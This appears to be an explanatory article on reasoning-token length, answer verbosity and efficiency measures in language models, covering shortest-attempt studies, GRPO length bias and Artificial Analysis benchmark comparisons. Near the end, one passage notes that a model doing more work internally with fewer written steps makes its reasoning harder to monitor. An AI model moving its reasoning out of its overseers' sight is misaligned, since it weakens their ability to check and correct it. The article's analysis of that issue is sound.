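The largest model was the least verbose in two families. In the GPT-4.1 family it was the most verbose, and in the Gemini 2.5 family it was about as verbose as the smallest, given the margins of error. OpenAI models' answers on HealthBench have also become shorter since GPT-5.1, but this evidence covers only one developer and one kind of question.

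Almost 90 percent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the clearest case in the table, comes from one-line coding requests. On those, Opus's median excess was 23 characters and Haiku's was 644. On unclear inputs, the two were nearly the same, at 218 and 231.

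## Reasoning length and problem-solving ability

Many models write reasoning tokens before they answer, and these should be treated separately from the visible text. They help solve the problem because the model can use intermediate results it wrote earlier, and the user may never read them. A competition problem may need 20,000 reasoning tokens.

### Difficulty, correctness and ability

Models usually write more reasoning on harder problems. When one model tries the same problem many times, its longer attempts are often wrong more often. A better model may write more reasoning than a worse one, or less. These statements compare different things, so a longer trace can go with a harder problem, a worse attempt and a better model all at once. Here is an invented example:

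| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, shorter attempts | 1,000 tokens, 90% correct | 3,000 tokens, 100% correct |
| Easy problem, longer attempts | 2,000 tokens, 70% correct | 5,000 tokens, 90% correct |
| Hard problem, shorter attempts | 4,000 tokens, 30% correct | 9,000 tokens, 75% correct |
| Hard problem, longer attempts | 6,000 tokens, 10% correct | 15,000 tokens, 55% correct |
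| Average | 3,250 tokens, 50% correct | 8,000 tokens, 80% correct |

Both models write more on the hard problem, and on each problem, each model's longer attempts are less accurate. But model B writes about two and a half times as much as model A and is much more accurate. If model B used a tenth as many tokens with the same accuracy, the more accurate model would be the one that writes less, and the other patterns would stay the same.

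Combining results from problems of different difficulty exaggerates the harm from length. Across both problems, Model A is right 80 percent of the time when it writes up to 2,000 tokens and 20 percent when it writes more, a gap of 60 points. On either problem alone, the gap is 20 points. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that models' reasoning was longer on average for questions they got wrong, and suggests that those questions were probably harder.

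### Choosing the shortest attempt

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, avoided this problem by comparing attempts at the same question. Four open reasoning models made 20 attempts at each of 90 problems from three mathematics competitions and the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond. For each question, Hassid and colleagues compared the attempt with the shortest reasoning, the attempt with the longest, and a random one, excluding attempts that never finished.

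| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% (7,083) | 47.7% (12,270) | 28.9% (19,098) |
| R1-Distill 32B | 60.0% (5,791) | 55.5% (11,218) | 37.8% (19,233) |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% (10,109) | 68.9% (14,685) | 56.7% (21,867) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 83.3% (12,750) | 78.2% (18,954) | 58.9% (24,615) |

*Accuracy on the mathematics problems, with average reasoning tokens in brackets.*

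The benefit of picking the shortest attempt varied. QwQ's gain over a random attempt amounted to two problems out of 90, and DeepSeek-R1 did very slightly worse on GPQA-Diamond. But picking the longest attempt lowered every model's score on the mathematics problems by at least 12 points.

The same models still wrote more on harder problems. Llama-Nemotron averaged 5,700 tokens on the easiest third of the mathematics problems and 16,600 on the hardest third. Within each third, its correct attempts were shorter than its wrong ones. But on the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond, correct attempts were as long as wrong ones or slightly longer for all four models. Those questions are multiple-choice, so many of the correct answers may have been guesses.

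Hassid and colleagues used the finding to design a method that starts several attempts in parallel, stops the rest once three finish, and takes a majority vote among those three. The method beat an ordinary majority vote at every token budget they tested and was up to 33 percent faster.

### Why longer attempts fail more often

A developer could improve a model by shortening its reasoning if the extra reasoning causes mistakes. But if the model reasons longer because it has made mistakes, shortening the reasoning would save tokens but correct few answers.

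*Re²* (2026) supports the second explanation. It sampled 128 attempts per problem and again found that longer ones were less accurate. In the cases it examined, the long attempts had usually gone wrong early, for example by choosing a bad approach, and the model rarely recovered however much it wrote.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested how length affects accuracy without such detours. They sampled 25 models repeatedly and paired attempts at the same question when a judge model found that both followed the same plan and one had at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. For reasoning models outside the R1-Distill family, the longer attempts were only 0.5 points less accurate on the MATH-500 benchmark, with an interval from 1.0 points less to no difference.

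For the R1-Distill family, the longer attempt was 1.9 points more accurate. Hassid and colleagues, who did not hold the plan fixed, had found that shorter attempts were more accurate for R1-Distill 32B. The two results are compatible if short attempts are more accurate mainly because the model found a good plan early. Wang and Reid also labelled the content of the extra tokens. Restating and elaborating made no difference to which attempt was right, but checking the work was more common in longer attempts that succeeded where the shorter one failed.

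Their method excludes attempts in which the model changed its plan, and long reasoning may help or harm most in those attempts. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models often reached the right answer, kept reasoning and ended with a wrong one. Extra reasoning therefore causes some errors, but a program would need the correct answer to stop each attempt at the right moment.

The effect of length also depends on how often a model solves a question. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length made little difference on questions a model nearly always or almost never solved. On the questions in between, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of the model's correct attempts, and fell when responses were shorter or longer than that.

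### The best reasoning length

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, looked for the number of reasoning steps at which a model is most accurate. They gave difficult competition problems to four sizes of Qwen2.5 and generated 60 solutions per problem, varying the length as much as possible. The best length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter one. The best length also rose with problem difficulty, and for the smallest model the correlation between the two was 0.57 across 100 problems.

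Their explanation treats a solution as *N* steps, each of which can fail in two ways:

accuracy ∝ [(1 − σ) × (1 − E)]^N

Here σ is the chance of setting up a step wrongly and *E* is the chance of working it out wrongly. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each one easier, so *E* falls, but it also gives the model more opportunities to set one up wrongly. A stronger model can handle bigger steps, so it needs fewer.

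Suppose a problem has 24 additions and each step has a 1 percent chance of being set up wrongly. A step's chance of a calculation error is the square of its number of additions, multiplied by 0.2 percent for a weaker model and 0.05 percent for a stronger one.

| Steps | Additions per step | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 75% | 78% |
| 12 | 2 | 80% | 87% |
| 6 | 4 | 77% | 90% |
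| 3 | 8 | 64% | 88% |

The weaker model does best with 12 steps and the stronger one with 6. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small GPT-2 models on long sums, where the best number of steps fell as they added layers. On sums with 24 additions, one model was right 96 percent of the time with 5 steps and 68 percent of the time with 24 steps. Reinforcement learning then moved that model towards 5 steps, although the reward depended only on the answer.

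The Qwen result comes from one model family and 30 problems per model, so the exact step counts are uncertain. The finding also does not imply that stronger models write less, because a model that does best with 4 steps may normally write 10.

*Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) reports that, within the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, reinforcement learning led larger, better models to settle on shorter reasoning. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives the same relationship from a different theory.

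Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, give evidence that the best reasoning length differs between models. They trained three small models with length penalties of varying strength, and accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On the AIME 2024 competition, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7 percent with about 6,600 tokens, but only 19.5 percent when it was trained without a penalty and used over 12,000. For Qwen3-1.7B, however, training without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best penalised version.

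They also sampled many attempts per problem and checked whether the most common answer was right. The accuracy of that answer kept improving with length, even where the accuracy of single attempts had levelled off or fallen. If four out of ten attempts are right and the other six all give different wrong answers, the most common answer is still right. Longer reasoning made such cases more common. The best length is therefore greater for someone who can run many attempts and use the most common answer.

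### A training formula that lengthens wrong answers

Reasoning also grew longer during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an influential early reasoning model, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was becoming more capable. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that some of the growth may come from the training formula.

The method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is one of those that favour answers whose rewards beat their group's average. An answer's advantage is

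A = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

GRPO also averages over the tokens of each answer, so the push that makes each token more or less likely is proportional to

A / |o|

where |o| is the length of the answer in tokens. Take two wrong answers with an advantage of −1. In a 1,000-token answer, each token gets a push of −0.001, and in a 4,000-token answer, −0.00025. The long wrong answer gets a quarter of the discouragement per token, so the model learns to make its wrong answers longer. For correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

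Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO, divides by the same constant for every answer and drops the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO, its answers kept growing even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Training it with Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter without hurting accuracy. They also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older training method, and found that all five divided by length, although PPO's formula does not.

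Later work disagrees about how much this matters. *R²PO* (2026) measured response lengths on 100 grade-school problems before and after a short run of GRPO. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the effect minor in GRPO, because correct and wrong answers roughly balance. It considers the effect large in a related method called GSPO, where correct answers dominate and the model's responses shrink. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a November guide to reinforcement learning, still presents Dr. GRPO as a standard fix.

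Even a small effect of this kind could strengthen the link between long reasoning and wrong answers in models trained this way. It also makes an increase in length during training poor evidence of better reasoning unless accuracy increases too.

### Measures of efficiency

An efficiency measure combines tokens with results. The simplest is

tokens per solved task = average tokens per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

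In the invented example, model A uses 6,500 tokens per success (3,250 / 0.5) and model B uses 10,000 (8,000 / 0.8), so model A looks more efficient even though it is the weaker model. But on the hard problem alone, model A uses 25,000 tokens per success and model B about 18,500. Model A's advantage comes entirely from the easy problem, so tokens per success need to be reported separately for each level of difficulty.

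Another measure is the score at a fixed token budget, but the ranking can change with the budget, as it did in Guedes de Souza and Panisson's tests.

Many current models have a setting for how much they reason, and an effort curve shows a model's score at each setting. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports these curves instead of single scores because they show both what a model can do and how much effort it takes. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its next flagship model, give each model's highest score at any effort, so they don't show how many tokens the score took.

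Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes scores and token counts for its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. On 1 September 2026, it reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58 at its lowest effort setting, using 13.1 million output tokens including reasoning, and 66 at its highest, using 143.7 million (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The highest setting used about eleven times as many tokens as the lowest and scored eight points more. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest raised the score from 65 to 66 and the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

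*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that more reasoning effort did not significantly improve scores on two tests of understanding other people's beliefs and intentions.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1

On 9 September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) scored both models 53 at maximum effort on a revised version of the index.

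| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 53 | 53 |
| Output tokens per task | 27,000 | 78,000 |
| Cost per task | $3.26 | $7.63 |

Astra looks far more efficient, but its tie with Fable 5.1 depends on the choice of benchmarks. On the earlier version of the index, Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 and Astra 61.2, according to OpenAI's announcement. Fable's extra tokens might have improved its score on those tasks but not on the newer set.

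Different tokenisers are unlikely to explain the gap in tokens. Anthropic said its 2026 tokeniser change could produce up to 35 percent more tokens for the same text. Even if Fable's tokeniser increased its count by that much, Fable would still have written more than twice as much.

Cost is also a separate measure, because companies can change prices without changing the model. Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On Artificial Analysis' tests of coding agents, it used a third of Sol's tokens per task but cost about 15 percent more. Those token counts and prices alone would have made it cost about a sixth less, so other parts of the bill, such as the text the model reads, probably shrank less. Prices can also fall. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the new model at $40 per million output tokens, down from $50 for Fable 5.1, so an identical answer would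 cost a fifth less to write.

A model that uses fewer tokens does not always answer faster. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists 54.3 million output tokens for Astra on a later version of the index, below the median of 72.6 million for comparable models. But Astra took 19.2 minutes per task, against a median of 12.6.

Hidden reasoning makes all these numbers harder to interpret. When a company reports only the number of reasoning tokens, outsiders cannot tell whether a model used them for checking, repetition or a failed approach. The number also doesn't measure computation, since a larger network does more work for each token. OpenAI says that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than Sol, and that this is one reason Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. Some of the work that Sol wrote down may now happen inside Astra's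 network, where it doesn't add to the token count.

### Efficiency as a sign of ability

Efficiency is a better sign of ability than the brevity of the final answer, because it takes success into account. A model can shorten its answer by leaving out something the user needs. If it shortens its reasoning by giving up early on hard problems, its score on them will fall.

Recent models still show no fixed relationship between ability and reasoning length. Astra scored six points higher than Sol with fewer tokens, while Fable 5.1 scored four points higher than Fable 5 with about 1.7 times as many. A ranking based only on using fewer tokens would have placed Fable 5.1 below Fable 5, despite its higher score.

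The most convincing evidence would be an effort curve that lies above another model's at every token budget, on problems hard enough that both sometimes fail. If the curves cross, one model is better for users with small budgets and the other for users with large ones. A single point on each curve, such as the tie at 53, cannot show whether they cross.
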